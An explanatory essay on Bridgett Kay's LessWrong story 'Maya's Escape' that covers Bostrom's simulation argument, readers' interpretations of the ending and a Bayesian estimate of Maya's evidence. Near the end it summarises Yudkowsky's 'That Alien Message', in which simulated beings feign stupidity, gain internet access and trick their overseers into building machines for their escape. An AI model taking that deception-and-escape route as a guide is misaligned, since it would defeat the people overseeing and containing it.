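# "Maya's Escape", Bridgett Kay's LessWrong story about a simulated world

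## What happens in "Maya's Escape", and who wrote it?

"Maya's Escape" is a short story by Bridgett Kay about an anxious young woman who does not believe she lives in a simulated world but still spends years asking the people who run it to let her out. Kay posted it in 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members write mainly about how to reason well and the risks of artificial intelligence. They also publish fiction there, and LessWrong's stated reason for this is that a good story can convey intuitions that are hard to explain directly.

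On her LessWrong profile, Kay calls herself a speculative fiction author and adds only that she is "behind on the project". She also writes about AI risk, and her *Meta Alignment: Communication Guide* offers advice for people who have to explain the subject to the general public. In a comment on the site, she recalls a dream in which she was somebody else, with memories that she made up as she needed them. To check whether she is dreaming, Kay pirouettes, and if she can keep turning without stopping, she is asleep. But the person she was in the dream had never danced, so the test did not occur to her. Kay does not connect the dream to "Maya's Escape" in the comment, but both involve someone inside a made-up world who lacks the means to find out that it is made up.

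The simulation hypothesis and motivated reasoning both matter from the story's first paragraph on. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that the world we experience is a computation run by someone outside it. Maya calls whoever might be running and watching her world "overseers". In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) answers questions about the argument that made the hypothesis famous, including whether people can see glitches in the world and whether anyone could compute a whole universe. Maya comes across both questions in her reading. Motivated reasoning is reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true.

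### A belief she disowns

When the story opens, Maya is a student in the last free therapy session of her semester. She does not believe that she lives in a simulation, and she knows that her hope of escaping one comes from motivated reasoning. She admits this to herself, and sometimes out loud, and she tells the therapist that admitting it keeps her from being delusional. Most people who caught themselves hoping for something on bad grounds would take that as a reason to stop, but because Maya has already conceded the point, nobody can correct her, and she is free to do everything a believer would do.

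The therapist isn't listening closely. She clicks her pen over an empty clipboard, and when Maya says that her fear has turned into despair, she restates this as anxiety that has become depressive. Maya has brought up the simulation three times in the hour, and each time the therapist has changed the subject, as Maya's friends and family usually do.

When Maya is asked how the despair shows itself, she describes her schooling. As a small child she envied her sister, who went to school every day, and she looked forward to learning about cursive writing, multiplication, dinosaurs and planets. Instead, teachers marked her handwriting as well as her answers in red ink. Her averages always mattered at home, and when she fell short she sat through lectures on responsibility and her future that ran past midnight, until she was crying too hard to breathe. She decided that school existed so that adults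 could "scrutinize my soul" and find out where it was lacking. If she wanted to learn something interesting, she did it in her own time.

University has turned out to be the same, except that failing a course also wastes the semester's money. Every field she looked into was disappearing, closed to new graduates, or already overcrowded with them, so she picked one that sounded fun.

This is what Maya wants to escape. She never says what she hopes to find outside the simulation, and another character raises the question of what it is like there. All her feelings are about the examinations inside it. Escape, for her, seems to mean a life in which nobody is grading her, and she seems to imagine it as leaving a simulation because that is the only theory available to her in which there is somewhere else to go.

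The session ends with a misunderstanding. Maya says she tried to treat her studies as a game and told herself to meet them with courage instead of despair. The therapist cuts in, congratulates her on managing so well, and invites her to email if anything comes up. On the way out, Maya finishes the sentence in her head. The pressure to feel courage had only made her fear worse, despair had won, and courage had become another thing she was bad at. The empty clipboard is ironic too, because it shows that the therapist isn't looking closely at Maya, despite being the one person in the story whose job is to do so for her own good.

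At home, after her daily five o'clock cry, Maya opens a chat channel where strangers argue over glitches in physics and whether anyone would waste so much computing power on us. She starts to type a reply but gives up, because she doubts that even the most careful people there would listen to reason. Her standard is stricter than anyone's in the channel. She thinks a hypothesis should start from some evidence, and that a conjecture can be consistent and mathematically sound but still false. By that standard, the simulation hypothesis is a dead end. "It was therefore with a clear conscience", Kay writes, that Maya set about contacting the overseers.

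The irony of the opening comes from that "therefore". Maya's argument against the hypothesis is decent, and a reader can agree with every step, but she then treats it as permission to go ahead.

### "Let me out"

She settles on a three-word message, "let me out", and first considers the scale on which the overseers might be watching. If they monitor only the cosmos, she can't reach them, since she is "not yet delusional enough" to think that she can drag stars about to spell words or build pulsars that blink in Morse code. If they monitor only the quantum realm, an undergraduate can't afford the equipment. Pulses of light, however, need only a cheap laser pointer. The "not yet" is funny and a little ominous, because Maya judges sanity by whether a person keeps to methods within her means, without considering whether anyone is there to receive the message.

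So she types the words a hundred times in a hundred languages. She goes outside and flashes them in Morse and in binary ASCII, which represents letters as ones and zeros, until a neighbourhood cat takes an interest. At the weekend she writes the message hundreds of times on each of several pieces of cardboard, then arranges them in a vacant lot to spell it out for anyone overhead. She photographs the result from her roof, adds it to the other attempts on her blog, and posts a link in the chat channel with the note "still no response from our overlords".

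Maya keeps this up long enough for it to become a running joke, and someone draws a meme about it. In the first panel, a character runs into an everyday frustration. The second panel is a photograph of Maya's message on a green background in the style of *The Matrix*. Other people put their own annoyances into the first panel and share it. This is lucky for Maya, who had wanted many beings to call out because she thought the overseers might overlook a single voice. A joke would serve this purpose as well as a plea if enough people repeated it.

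Maya is more like the people who share the meme as a joke than she seems. They are talking about a bad day. She is supposed to mean the words literally, but she says she doesn't, and the reasons she gives are exams and money.

Kay also leaves the reader to notice that Maya, who is sick of scrutiny, plans to escape it by attracting the attention of beings who, if they exist, have been watching her all along. Maya never asks what these overseers might think of her.

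Her best friend, Hailey, is the first person in the story to discuss the project with her. They have pooled their money for a pizza and are watching old films. The pizza has got Maya talking about money, which she thinks is another form of evaluation, one where those who fail can fall ill or starve. Hailey suggests sending prime numbers, as people searching for extraterrestrial intelligence do. Maya has already considered primes, but they occur in nature, for instance in the life cycles of cicadas, and people use them all the time in cryptography, so they would not stand out. They also would not tell the overseers what she wants. Hailey points out that "let me out" is a very common thing to say. Maya answers that she wants a sudden spike in places where the overseers would not expect it.

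Then Maya repeats that she doesn't really believe any of this and is only shouting into the void, and she asks whether Hailey believes it. Hailey says of course not, but when Maya asks why, Hailey has to chew for a while. Maya can see that her friend answered first and is now looking for a reason. Maya confesses to a similar fault in herself, but Hailey's answer is the common-sense one, so nobody sends her to a therapist for it. Hailey eventually warns that the world outside may well be worse than this one, which Maya will remember in the last scene.

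That evening is also the last time Maya denies holding the belief. Over the years, she graduates and finds work, where metrics and quarterly reviews replace her grades. The meme dies out, but Maya keeps typing and flashing her message, and she repeats it aloud every night before she falls asleep.

Maya has also begun to look for replies, with some encouragement from her small online following. This is more dangerous than sending messages, because she can find a possible reply in anything with writing on it, whereas the silence after she aims a laser pointer at the sky is at least some check on her. She tries web pages, temporary passcodes, number plates and billboards. On holiday with her parents, she picks up a sheet of paper that has blown against her ankles and is about to throw it away when she thinks that the paper may have found her for a reason. She spends the rest of the trip reading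 litter. On the last day her mother texts Hailey to ask for help, in one of the very few moments that Kay shows from outside Maya's point of view.

### Jun

Hailey tries to help by connecting Maya with Jun, a cheerful young man who wants to start a *Dungeons & Dragons* group. As game-master, he will invent the game's world and run it for the other players. Maya tries to put him off, but agrees to join after two hours of hearing about his setting, his new gaming table and the snacks he plans to serve. At the first session, she watches the dice for patterns that might be a message from the overseers, but Jun keeps interrupting with questions about her character. When she picks a home village, he hands her a folder with a map and details of its economy, businesses and leading villagers. He explains that he cannot travel much, so he makes little worlds for others to explore, and that he means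 to see all of this one someday.

The distraction works, and Maya forgets to scan the clouds and the grass cuttings on their first date. They walk in the park, eat from a food truck and end up at his flat, where he tries to teach her the board game Go. His one annoying habit is drifting off in the middle of a conversation and fidgeting or doodling until he comes back to himself, but she can live with that.

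Being liked is harder for Maya. She sees falling for someone as another way to be judged. She thinks Jun is examining her soul more deeply than anyone ever has, and she has never been so afraid of falling short. She takes comfort that he has not found her lacking so far, as if she could still fail. By this point she has already felt judged at school, at work and over money, and it does not occur to her that love might be different.

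Her mother makes it worse over coffee. She asks about the date, barely holding back a grin, and Maya realizes that her mother and Hailey have been talking. Her mother says everyone has been worried because Maya was going from one obsession to the next, and that stress is easier to deal with in company. Maya takes this to mean that people have been judging even her fear of being judged. Her mother has a point, though, because Maya has been more engaged since she met Jun and has almost stopped looking for messages. Her mother adds that she would like grandchildren before she is eighty, but that there is no pressure. Maya says nothing about bringing more people into a world she is desperate to leave. Maya also tells Jun there is no pressure when she passes on her family's invitation to a Sunday barbecue.

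He says he would love to come. He is tired that night and asks whether they can stay in and watch a film, and Maya agrees without being sure what she is agreeing to. He falls asleep soon after the film starts, and she sits watching him, nearly at ease. Then he starts repeating the same three words in his sleep, and she is terrified.

Maya listens until she is certain of the words, which Kay does not yet reveal. She gets up quietly and looks round the flat, where the posters, the carpet and the couch are all ordinary. The stones from their last game of go are still on the board, and she thinks they could be Morse code, with one black stone for a dot and two in a row for a dash. She looks behind the screen where Jun keeps his scrap paper. She remembers Hailey's old warning and all the years of fear and despair, and laughs a little, with tears in her eyes. Jun has written "Let me in" over and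 over, where a reader would probably expect "let me out", which appears on nearly every page of the story.

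## How does the story use the simulation hypothesis?

In "Maya's Escape", Maya and the strangers in her chat channel argue directly about the simulation hypothesis, mostly by asking whether the universe looks like something a computer would produce. Nobody mentions Bostrom or states his argument. He reasons from the number of simulations that advanced civilizations are likely to run, and he doesn't conclude that we live in one. Much, though not all, of what the characters say therefore doesn't address his argument.

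### Counting simulated people

Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003, in a paper called *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* He claims that at least one of these propositions is true:

- Humanity is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it would have the technology to simulate whole populations of conscious people.
- Civilizations that reach that stage are extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of their own history.
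- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

To see why, let P be the share of civilizations like ours that survive to the posthuman stage. Let I be the share of those survivors that want to simulate their ancestors, and N the average number of simulations that each interested civilization runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, then the fraction of all humanlike observers who live in simulations is:

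fSIM = (P × I × N) / (P × I × N + 1)

P × I × N is the average number of simulated histories per civilization, and the 1 is the real history that each civilization lives through.

Suppose that one civilization in ten survives, that one in ten of the survivors takes an interest, and that each interested civilization runs a thousand simulations. There are then ten simulated histories for every real one, so 10 in 11 observers, or about 91%, live in simulations. If each interested civilization runs a million simulations instead, the share rises above 99.9%. If only one civilization in a million survives and the other original numbers stay the same, the share drops to about one in ten thousand. When N is large, the share can be small only if P or I is close to zero. These two cases are the propositions about extinction and lack of interest.

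Bostrom gets from this fraction to a belief about yourself by arguing that if most people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and nothing in your experience tells you whether you do, you should think you probably do. Some people object that we might live before anyone has built the simulations. He replies that simulated people could say the same, and that if everyone guessed this, almost everyone would be wrong.

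The argument also depends on simulated people having experiences. Bostrom assumed this in 2003, but some philosophers of mind deny it. Bostrom thinks the argument is basically sound. He gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number, partly because a number could suggest more precision than he has. He sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the three propositions, so he thinks each deserves some non-negligible probability.

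### What the chat channel gets right

The debate in Maya's chat channel starts with glitches. A user called IronMouse5 has argued that a copy of a copy of a copy of a universe ought to have them, and that ours doesn't. Another user, Creative Wombat, asks about the Hubble tension, a real disagreement in cosmology over how fast the universe is expanding. Calculations from the afterglow of the early universe, using the standard model of cosmology, give about 67 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years). Many measurements of nearby galaxies give about 73. Either one method has a flaw that nobody has found, or the standard model is missing something.

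IronMouse5 had defined a glitch as a sudden inconsistency in the established laws of physics, like a part of a video game where gravity stops working. By that definition the Hubble tension doesn't qualify, because nobody has seen the expansion rate jump from one value to the other. Two ways of inferring the same number disagree, and IronMouse5 is right that an unsolved problem is not proof of a simulation. (A user called Tom Rigel then claims to have solved this one and offers to send everybody a PDF.)

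Creative Wombat fairly objects, though, that IronMouse5 can't treat the lack of glitches as evidence against a simulation while dismissing everything that looks like a glitch.

Bostrom would discount the evidence that both of them use. Anyone able to simulate conscious people could presumably also prevent glitches, hide their visible effects, edit the brains of people who had noticed one, or rerun the simulation from a saved point. A universe that seems to have no glitches is therefore about what we should expect whether or not it is simulated. Reports of glitches don't help much either, since people hallucinate, misremember and lie in any kind of world.

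IronMouse5's other objection is that creating a universe this big for a few conscious beings on one small planet would waste an immense amount of computation. Bostrom answers that the simulators would only have to include enough to convince the people inside, and could leave out distant or microscopic things until somebody looked. Video games already do this by drawing only what the player can see. Even if complete simulations were possible, Bostrom thinks we would be unlikely to live in one, because the same computing power could run vastly more simplified ones.

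IronMouse5 adds that Fermi's paradox demonstrates that intelligent life is exceedingly rare. The paradox is that the galaxy seems old and large enough to have produced many civilizations, but we see no sign of any. Rarity is only one explanation. Civilizations might also tend to destroy themselves before anyone can detect them, which would have given IronMouse5 a better argument. Bostrom says that if we found hazards that destroy practically every advanced civilization, the extinction proposition would become more likely and the simulation hypothesis less likely. The absence of visible civilizations is only weak evidence of such hazards, but it is more relevant to the argument than the size of the universe, which hardly matters.

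In the last reply Kay shows, a user called Cadre of Mind asks why anyone should think the universe was simulated for us, when we could be a by-product. This answers the complaint about waste, because a universe that looks extravagant as a home for humans might be the right size for some other purpose. But it makes Bostrom's counting harder. He concentrates on simulations that civilizations run of their own ancestors because he thinks the reasoning is more solid there. Simulators might also create people and worlds quite unlike their own, and he is less sure that we can estimate our chances by grouping very different kinds of observers together.

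These possibilities also matter for Maya's campaign, which depends on overseers who are watching but haven't noticed her yet. In the less computationally demanding simulations that Bostrom describes, people's brains are part of the program, so whoever runs it could read their thoughts and even predict where they were about to look. Such overseers would know what Maya wanted before she picked up the laser pointer. Her plan makes more sense if Cadre of Mind is right and the overseers are mainly interested in something else. A sudden spike in an odd message might then catch their attention, if they can recognize it as a message.

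### Does Maya's rule refute Bostrom?

Maya thinks the channel has started in the wrong place, since a hypothesis should begin with some evidence. This is a sensible rule for the argument she is reading. Someone who first imagines a simulation and then looks for oddities in physics to support it could do the same for a world dreamed by a sleeping giant, or for any number of other consistent ideas.

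But the rule doesn't weaken Bostrom's argument much, since it starts from evidence about the physical limits of computation and what mature technology might be able to build. He also distinguishes his argument from the traditional sceptical puzzle, in which you can't rule out that a demon is deceiving you about everything. Bostrom assumes our ordinary picture of the world is correct, and argues that this picture gives us reason to accept that at least one of his three propositions is true.

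Bostrom can therefore agree with Maya that nobody has found direct evidence of a simulation. If she accepts his argument and still calls the hypothesis a dead end, she has to believe that nearly all civilizations like ours die out before they can simulate their past, or that the survivors hardly ever do so. She offers no evidence for either. If she applied her rule to all three propositions, she would probably end up unsure which was true, as Bostrom is. He says that people who hear the argument often find one proposition obviously true but disagree about which, and he thinks that many of them, if not all, are overconfident.

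Maya could do better by asking for evidence for his premises. Nobody has simulated a conscious person, and a forecast about what a civilization could do with far better computers is weaker evidence than an experiment. Other critics worry that the argument is circular, because if we live in a simulation, our physics may describe only the simulated world, and we can't use it to work out what computers outside can do. Bostrom replies that if we are in a simulation, one of his three propositions is already true, and if we aren't, our evidence about computers describes the real world and his argument holds. This answers the worry about circularity, but someone can still doubt that any computer could produce a mind.

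A reader convinced by Bostrom would still have no reason to behave like Maya. Bostrom says we should do roughly the same things whether or not we live in a simulation, and he recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals. The hypothesis has changed his daily life much less than Maya's, although he takes it much more seriously than she says she does.

### Hailey's warning

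Hailey doesn't believe in the simulation either, but she gives Maya a reason to stay inside it. She says that if she were creating a universe, she would try to make it nicer than her own, so if somebody created this one, theirs must be very bad. This follows only if the creators share Hailey's motives and are good enough at making universes to get what they wanted.

Maya questions the overseers' motive. They might have been running an experiment to find out what kinds of universe they could simulate, and ours might be awful by accident. In that case, we could infer nothing about conditions outside from the misery here. Hailey partly agrees, but says that escaping would still be a big risk, because there is no reason to think the other universe is any better and Maya probably couldn't adapt to a universe she wasn't "grown for".

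Bostrom thinks it is unclear how we could estimate whether the simulators' world resembles ours, except perhaps by speculating about why they would make simulations. The two friends speculate about this over pizza, but they overlook the motive in his original argument, which is to simulate one's own ancestors. People with that motive want the simulated past to be accurate, whether or not it was pleasant. Their world would be the future of a history like ours, and it could have turned out better or worse.

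Hailey thinks that a bad simulation points to a worse world outside. Some philosophers have used the simulation hypothesis to argue nearly the opposite, to explain why a good God would allow earthquakes and disease, which no human being chose. As Bostrom describes their proposal, the simulators may have chosen these things, and the reality that God created outside the simulation may contain no natural evils at all. Neither Hailey nor these philosophers know anything about the people who would have made these choices.

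Kay later introduces Jun, a world-builder with a different motive. He can't travel much and invents game worlds for other people to explore, and he doesn't say he is trying to improve on the real world. If the overseers are like Jun, Hailey's inference fails, although their own lives might still be somewhat confined.

Her point about adapting is better, because it doesn't depend on anybody's motives. In the film *The Matrix*, people lie in pods with their brains connected to a computer, and those who escape have bodies to wake up in. A person in one of Bostrom's simulations has no body anywhere else, and her mind is part of the computation. To let Maya out, the overseers would have to build something for her to live in and move her mind into it. Bostrom mentions that simulators could "uplift" people into their own level of reality, so this isn't absurd. But Maya talks as if the overseers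 could simply release her, when she would be asking strangers to remake her for a place she knows nothing about.

Neither of them considers how an answer might affect everyone else. Bostrom cites the philosopher Preston Greene, who argues that if people found experimental proof that they were in a simulation, their history would stop resembling an unsimulated one. Simulators who wanted to study an ordinary civilization might then shut the simulation down. Bostrom agrees that we probably shouldn't run such an experiment, though he doubts that we could design one that works. By this reasoning, Maya's messages are probably harmless, since a person in an unsimulated world could also wave a laser pointer about. The clear reply she spends years hoping for would be more dangerous.

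### Kay's own doubts about reality

The dream in which Kay didn't think to pirouette was set at a high-school swim meet. She had just won her race when her coach, Catherine, who had been hostile until then, gently told her that she was dreaming. Kay didn't believe her. She could examine her surroundings in fine detail, and she remembered a whole life as this student and nothing of her real one. They argued for some time before Kay woke up, shaken and grieving for the life she had left.

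Kay was most disturbed that Catherine, a character in the dream, knew a truth that Kay did not. In a later post, she looks at each part of the experience and decides that none of it was extraordinary. Dream characters often break out of their roles, as when somebody you trust turns on you in a nightmare, and people rarely conclude from this that a hostile mind is living in their head. Catherine's knowledge puzzled Kay more, but she compares it to remembering something while awake, thinking it can't be right, and then finding out that it is. She also decides that she had dreamed only the swim meet and what came after it, not an entire lifetime, and had made up memories when the argument called for them.

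The dream works much like the simulations in Bostrom's answer about computing power, which need less computation because details appear only when somebody asks for them. Bostrom himself compares simulations to dreams, pointing out that our brains usually keep us from realizing that we are dreaming, even though dreams are full of anomalies. He expects that advanced simulators could keep people from noticing a simulation at least as well.

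In *Halloween thread rationalists horrors*, a LessWrong discussion of members' eeriest experiences, a commenter describes a very similar dream and concludes that if we can test whether we are in "the matrix" and get out, we have a way to define and test reality. If we can't, we may as well call this world reality, because saying that it might be a matrix predicts nothing. This is close to Maya's own rule, and if she followed it, she would put the laser pointer away. Bostrom also thinks that calling a simulated world unreal makes nothing clearer, but he thinks we could find evidence for a simulation, most obviously if the simulators opened a window in front of us with a message saying so.

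Kay's explanation of her dream didn't end her doubts. She writes that she still often questions and tests her reality. Maya also keeps checking after she has argued herself out of the reason for it, though her checking takes up more of her life than Kay's test, which is a pirouette.

Kay adds that her attempts to contact time travellers, not the dream, are the weirdest thing she has discussed online. She calls these attempts experiments and says she did provide a "grounding explanation" for them. She doesn't say that they inspired "Maya's Escape", but they resemble Maya's project because in both cases somebody is trying to reach people who may not exist, and getting no reply wouldn't show whether they do.

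## What does the ending mean, and how did readers take it?

The story ends when Maya, after years of sending messages, finds "Let me in" written on Jun's scrap paper. This might be an answer to her messages, but Kay doesn't explain who wants to be let in, or into what. Readers who want to know have to go back to the few scenes with Jun.

### The clues about Jun

His first odd moment comes at the gaming table, shortly after he tells Maya that he intends to explore "this world" when he has the means. She asks where he would like to go. He says everywhere, but breaks off before naming what he would settle for now. He stares at the table and fiddles with the dice, then looks up blinking, as though disoriented, and seems like himself again. He then says he would settle for exploring the park with her on Friday.

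On a first reading, he is a nervous man working up the courage to ask someone out. After the last line, he could also be someone whose connection has dropped for a moment. His plan to explore "this world" also gains a second meaning. He could be a person who can't afford to travel the Earth or a visitor from outside, and "the means" could be money or a way in.

Jun's lapses continue once he and Maya are dating, and they end as soon as her own mind begins to wander. Someone using him to send her a message might well try while she was paying attention and give up when she stopped. A boyfriend who noticed that she looked bored would also start paying attention again. Jun is doodling when she invites him to the barbecue, so Maya, who has spent years reading number plates and litter, may have sat across from the message that evening without reading it.

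Then he repeats three words in his sleep. They are presumably the words on the paper, since the scene would make little sense otherwise, but Kay never says so.

Kay also never says what the stones on the go board spell. Maya starts to read them as Morse code, but her thought trails off. By her scheme, "let me in" needs thirteen dots and dashes, or eighteen black stones, and an unfinished game could easily have that many. But Morse code also needs gaps between letters, and Maya has no rule for the gaps, the white stones or the direction in which to read the board. Without those rules, she could probably find a message in most games. She may even be decoding her own moves, since the weaker player in go usually takes black and Jun was teaching her.

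The words on Jun's paper are harder to dismiss than Maya's suspicions, because Kay states as fact that they are there, while she usually presents the suspicions as Maya's thoughts. Still, she doesn't confirm that anyone is simulating Maya's world.

### What readers made of "let me in"

The story drew about a dozen comments, mostly short and all friendly. One reader said that the last line gave them chills. Another could imagine the story as an episode of *Black Mirror*, a British television series that often shows new technology harming people. A third enjoyed reading it, "or at least I had strong emotions at times". Nobody argued about the simulation hypothesis, which is a little surprising on a forum where people like to argue. But people who dislike a short story often don't comment, so these responses don't show what LessWrong readers as a whole thought of it.

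The most developed interpretation in the comments explains the ending without any overseers. On this reading, "let me in" expresses Jun's desire for intimacy, and Maya uses a fantasy about a simulation to defend herself against that desire and the fear of being judged that comes with it. People do say "let me in" to a partner who keeps them at a distance, and Kay never shows Maya telling Jun about the laser pointer or the years of messages. The timing also fits, because Maya finds a reason to fear Jun just when she is nearly at ease beside him, though he only wanted to watch a film. The commenter admired how directly Kay shows this by having Maya reinterpret the phrase.

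The scrap paper is a problem for this reading. A man who wants his girlfriend to open up might say so in his sleep, but he probably wouldn't write it over and over and leave the pages behind a screen. He has also been drifting off since their first game, before they had a relationship for her to keep him out of. Even if the paper symbolizes what he wants, somebody in the story still has to have written on it, and this reading doesn't adequately explain why he would.

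Another commenter takes the ending more literally and imagines a sequel in which Maya persuades Jun to say something true about where he grew up, and perhaps visits his family or peers there. The commenter thinks Jun has already leaked so much about the place that telling her it exists might do no harm. On this reading, Jun is an outsider who has been keeping a secret, which explains his interest in "this world". Maya herself seems to conclude something similar. The words on the paper remind her of Hailey's warning that the world outside may be worse, and people in a bad enough world might ask to be let into hers.

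But Jun is already inside, with a flat, a couch and a new gaming table, so he has no obvious reason to ask for entry. The idea works better if he is an ordinary man and somebody outside is trying to get in through him. Kay twice describes him as being himself again after a lapse, which could mean that he was partly someone else during it. No commenter suggests this reading.

It also raises the question of why anyone who runs a world would need permission to enter it. Perhaps the people asking don't run it. Maya has always thought of whoever is outside as an overseer with the power to release her, but there could also be people outside who have no more control over the simulation than she does. One of them might have spent years sending messages to her world while she was sending messages to theirs.

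One reader found the story sad, but also "bittersweet and lovely", and hoped that Maya and Jun would find love and solace with each other, since it is rare to meet someone who understands exactly what you are going through. This hope makes sense wherever Jun comes from, because both of them repeat a plea to somebody who hasn't answered, and Maya is unlikely to meet another person who does that. His company may be less comforting if her own interpretation is right, because then he wants to enter the world that she is desperate to leave, which would be good evidence that there is nowhere better to go.

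One comment, about the clash between the mundane and the supernatural, compares the story to "Your Book Review: Real Raw News". Blake Neff, a producer for a conservative podcast and radio show, wrote that review for the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose *Book Review Contest 2024 Winners* (2024) lists it among the finalists. The review is about a website that regularly publishes "fantastical, false stories", according to McCarthy's *A look behind Real Raw News’ sensational (and fabricated) headlines* (2021). Neff writes in *Real Raw News* (2024) that in the site's stories, Donald Trump is still president and has only given up the public side of the job to lure his enemies out of hiding. In the discussion at Astral Codex Ten, a reader quotes a question from the review about what happens if you choose to believe the story you find most enjoyable. That question could also apply to Maya for most of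 "Maya's Escape", though by the last scene she isn't enjoying the story she believes.

### Kay's reply

"That ambiguity was my intention!" Kay wrote in the comments, adding that she likes the concept of the "(metaphorical) death of the author".

The phrase is the title of a 1967 essay by the French critic Roland Barthes. He argued against using an author's intentions or biography to explain the ultimate meaning of a text, and thought readers' interpretations should matter more. In the passage titled *Roland Barthes on the Death of the Author* (1977), he concludes that readers can come into their own only "at the cost of the death of the Author".

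In her reply, Kay tells readers what she intended but then praises a theory under which her intention doesn't settle what the story means. By that theory, a reader who thinks Jun is plainly an outsider can still think so after reading Kay's explanation. Barthes would also have objected to using Kay's dream about the swim meet to explain Maya.

Kay intended the ending to be ambiguous, but that doesn't make every interpretation equally good. Readers can still ask which explanation fits the text better and how much Maya should believe given her evidence.

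### How much should Maya believe?

Someone who searches for replies as widely as Maya does will find matches by luck. As an example with invented numbers, suppose she checks twenty pieces of text a day for five years, and each has a one in ten thousand chance of containing something she would accept as a reply. She would check 36,500 texts and could expect three or four matches, with about a 97% chance of at least one, even if nobody had ever tried to contact her.

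Jun's paper is better evidence than a number plate that happens to look meaningful. The phrase on it is almost Maya's own, with one word reversed. Jun has written it many times and seems to say it in his sleep. Maya also knows him well, and she wasn't searching his flat when she first heard the phrase.

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine how surprising this is with how unlikely a message was to begin with:

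odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if someone outside is sending a message ÷ chance of it if nobody is)

Suppose that, before she met Jun, the odds that someone outside would try to reach her through a person she knew were one to a million. If someone were doing this, the chance that she would see what she saw might be one in ten, since they could have chosen many other messages. If nobody were doing it and Jun had never heard of her campaign, the chance that he would repeat this phrase might be one in a hundred thousand. The evidence is then ten thousand times more likely if there is a sender, so the odds rise by that factor to one to a hundred, or a probability of about 1%.

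But Jun might well have heard of Maya's campaign. He could have seen her meme while it was popular, though it died out long before they met. Hailey, who introduced them because she was worried about Maya, might also have told him why. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he knew, and a one in five hundred chance that, if he did, he would scribble the reversed phrase and mutter it in his sleep. That raises the chance of the evidence without a sender to about one in a thousand. The evidence is then only about a hundred times more likely if there is a sender, and the odds of a sender come to roughly one to ten thousand.

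So the night at Jun's flat should raise Maya's odds on the idea about a hundredfold, and she should still think it very probably false. To reach even odds on the same evidence, she would have to start at about one to a hundred. Bostrom's argument wouldn't justify those starting odds by itself. It concerns whether people like us live in a simulation, and Maya could think that quite likely without expecting the simulators to contact her through her boyfriend.

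"Let me in" could also have an ordinary explanation that doesn't involve the meme. Maya finds the paper behind the screen that Jun uses to hide his notes from the players, so the phrase could be part of a puzzle or something a ghost says at a door in his next adventure. He might then mutter it in his sleep because he had been working on it all week. No commenter proposes this.

Readers have different evidence from Maya's because they know she is in a story. One commenter expected that simulation theory could turn out to be true in her universe because the main character "believes in simulation theory". Maya denies believing it in the first sentence, but the commenter judges her by what she does, and is right that writers tend to give a character's strange idea some basis. Kay also chose the three-word phrase on purpose, even though it may be a coincidence within Maya's world. But her choice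 doesn't show which explanation is right, because a story about a frightened woman misreading her boyfriend would have needed the same phrase.

Maya could easily find out more by waking Jun and asking him. If he said the words were for Thursday's game and showed her the rest of the adventure, she could stop worrying about the paper. If he knew something about her that she had never told anyone, she would have much better evidence than a doodle. The commenter who imagined a sequel has her question him in much this way, but Kay ends the story while he is still asleep.

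## Where does it stand among LessWrong's fiction, and is it about AI?

The heroine of a typical rationalist story would probably have woken Jun and questioned him. LessWrong describes rationalist fiction as stories about characters who solve the problems in their world by thinking, where the reader could have found the answer first. Sherlock Holmes doesn't count, because he explains his solution afterwards. Other stories on the site are closer to hard science fiction. They take the rules of a world to extreme conclusions, and the characters often exploit those rules until they are more or less gods.

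Maya shares some of these characters' habits. She asks for evidence before she will consider a hypothesis, and she works out which overseers she could safely signal. Kay also puts all the clues about Jun in plain view. But Kay never says what they imply, and Maya's reasoning doesn't bring her any closer to leaving.

### Yudkowsky's escape story

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and writes about AI risk, helped start the genre. In his best-known novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry grew up loving science and investigates magic by experiment. He uses reasoning to solve problems that other wizards have stopped thinking about.

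Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" (2008) is much closer to Kay's. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to change brightness, one every second, in a sequence timed for observers on Earth. Most people first think of a binary message. More careful thinkers reply that anybody who can make stars flicker could have used a big flashlight, and that people who call it a "message" are already assuming a lot about the cause.

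The flickering stops after about a month and a half and some four million bits. The bits form a grid, and one of the two leading theories is that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More grids arrive, ten years apart, and physicists use them to work out the laws of motion in the other world. Millennia later, they see that tentacled creatures are trying to teach them the word "rock". They become reasonably certain that their own universe is a simulation running on a computer in the creatures' world.

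The humans then plan their escape. They avoid looking for bugs in the simulation because they might shut themselves down. Instead, they study the aliens' psychology, pretend to be stupid, and talk the aliens into giving them access to the aliens' internet. Finally, they trick one of the aliens into mixing some vials that arrive in the post, and the mixture builds the machines they need. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything.

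Like Maya, these people want the beings who run their world to let them out, but they are much better at catching their own mistakes. To test their theories of the first grid, they show only its first 32 rows to gifted students who have never seen the data, and check how well the students' models predict the remaining 224. A theory that someone has only adjusted to fit the rows they have seen will usually fail. Maya never tests herself this way. She could have picked an unusual word each morning and counted only that word as a reply, but she reads whatever blows against her ankles and decides afterwards whether it means something.

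She also has far less evidence. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently, so a much more intelligent mind could learn a great deal from very little. But he accepts that nobody can learn about something from data that have no correlation with it. If the overseers have no influence on litter, even a genius would learn nothing about them by reading it.

### Two recent stories about self-deception

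Kay is more interested in how a person can reason well and still fool herself. Some other recent LessWrong stories are also about this. The narrator of "The Company Man" is an engineer who improves a short-video app's algorithms. He knows the app harms people, and he avoids guilt by calling himself, with heavy irony, a corporate psychopath. He thinks this is good for his mental health.

Maya does much the same when she admits to motivated reasoning. Both notice a fault in themselves and treat noticing it as permission to carry on. His self-deception does more harm to other people, though, because some of the app's users are small children, while Maya's mostly takes up her own evenings.

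"The Company Man" also divided its readers more than "Maya's Escape" did. One reader felt disgusted throughout and asked why so many others had enjoyed it. Some replied that they recognized the characters from the technology industry, or that the story filled in ideas they had only heard mentioned in passing. No commenter on "Maya's Escape" asked why others liked it. Maya is easier to like, and at least one reader wanted her to end up happy.

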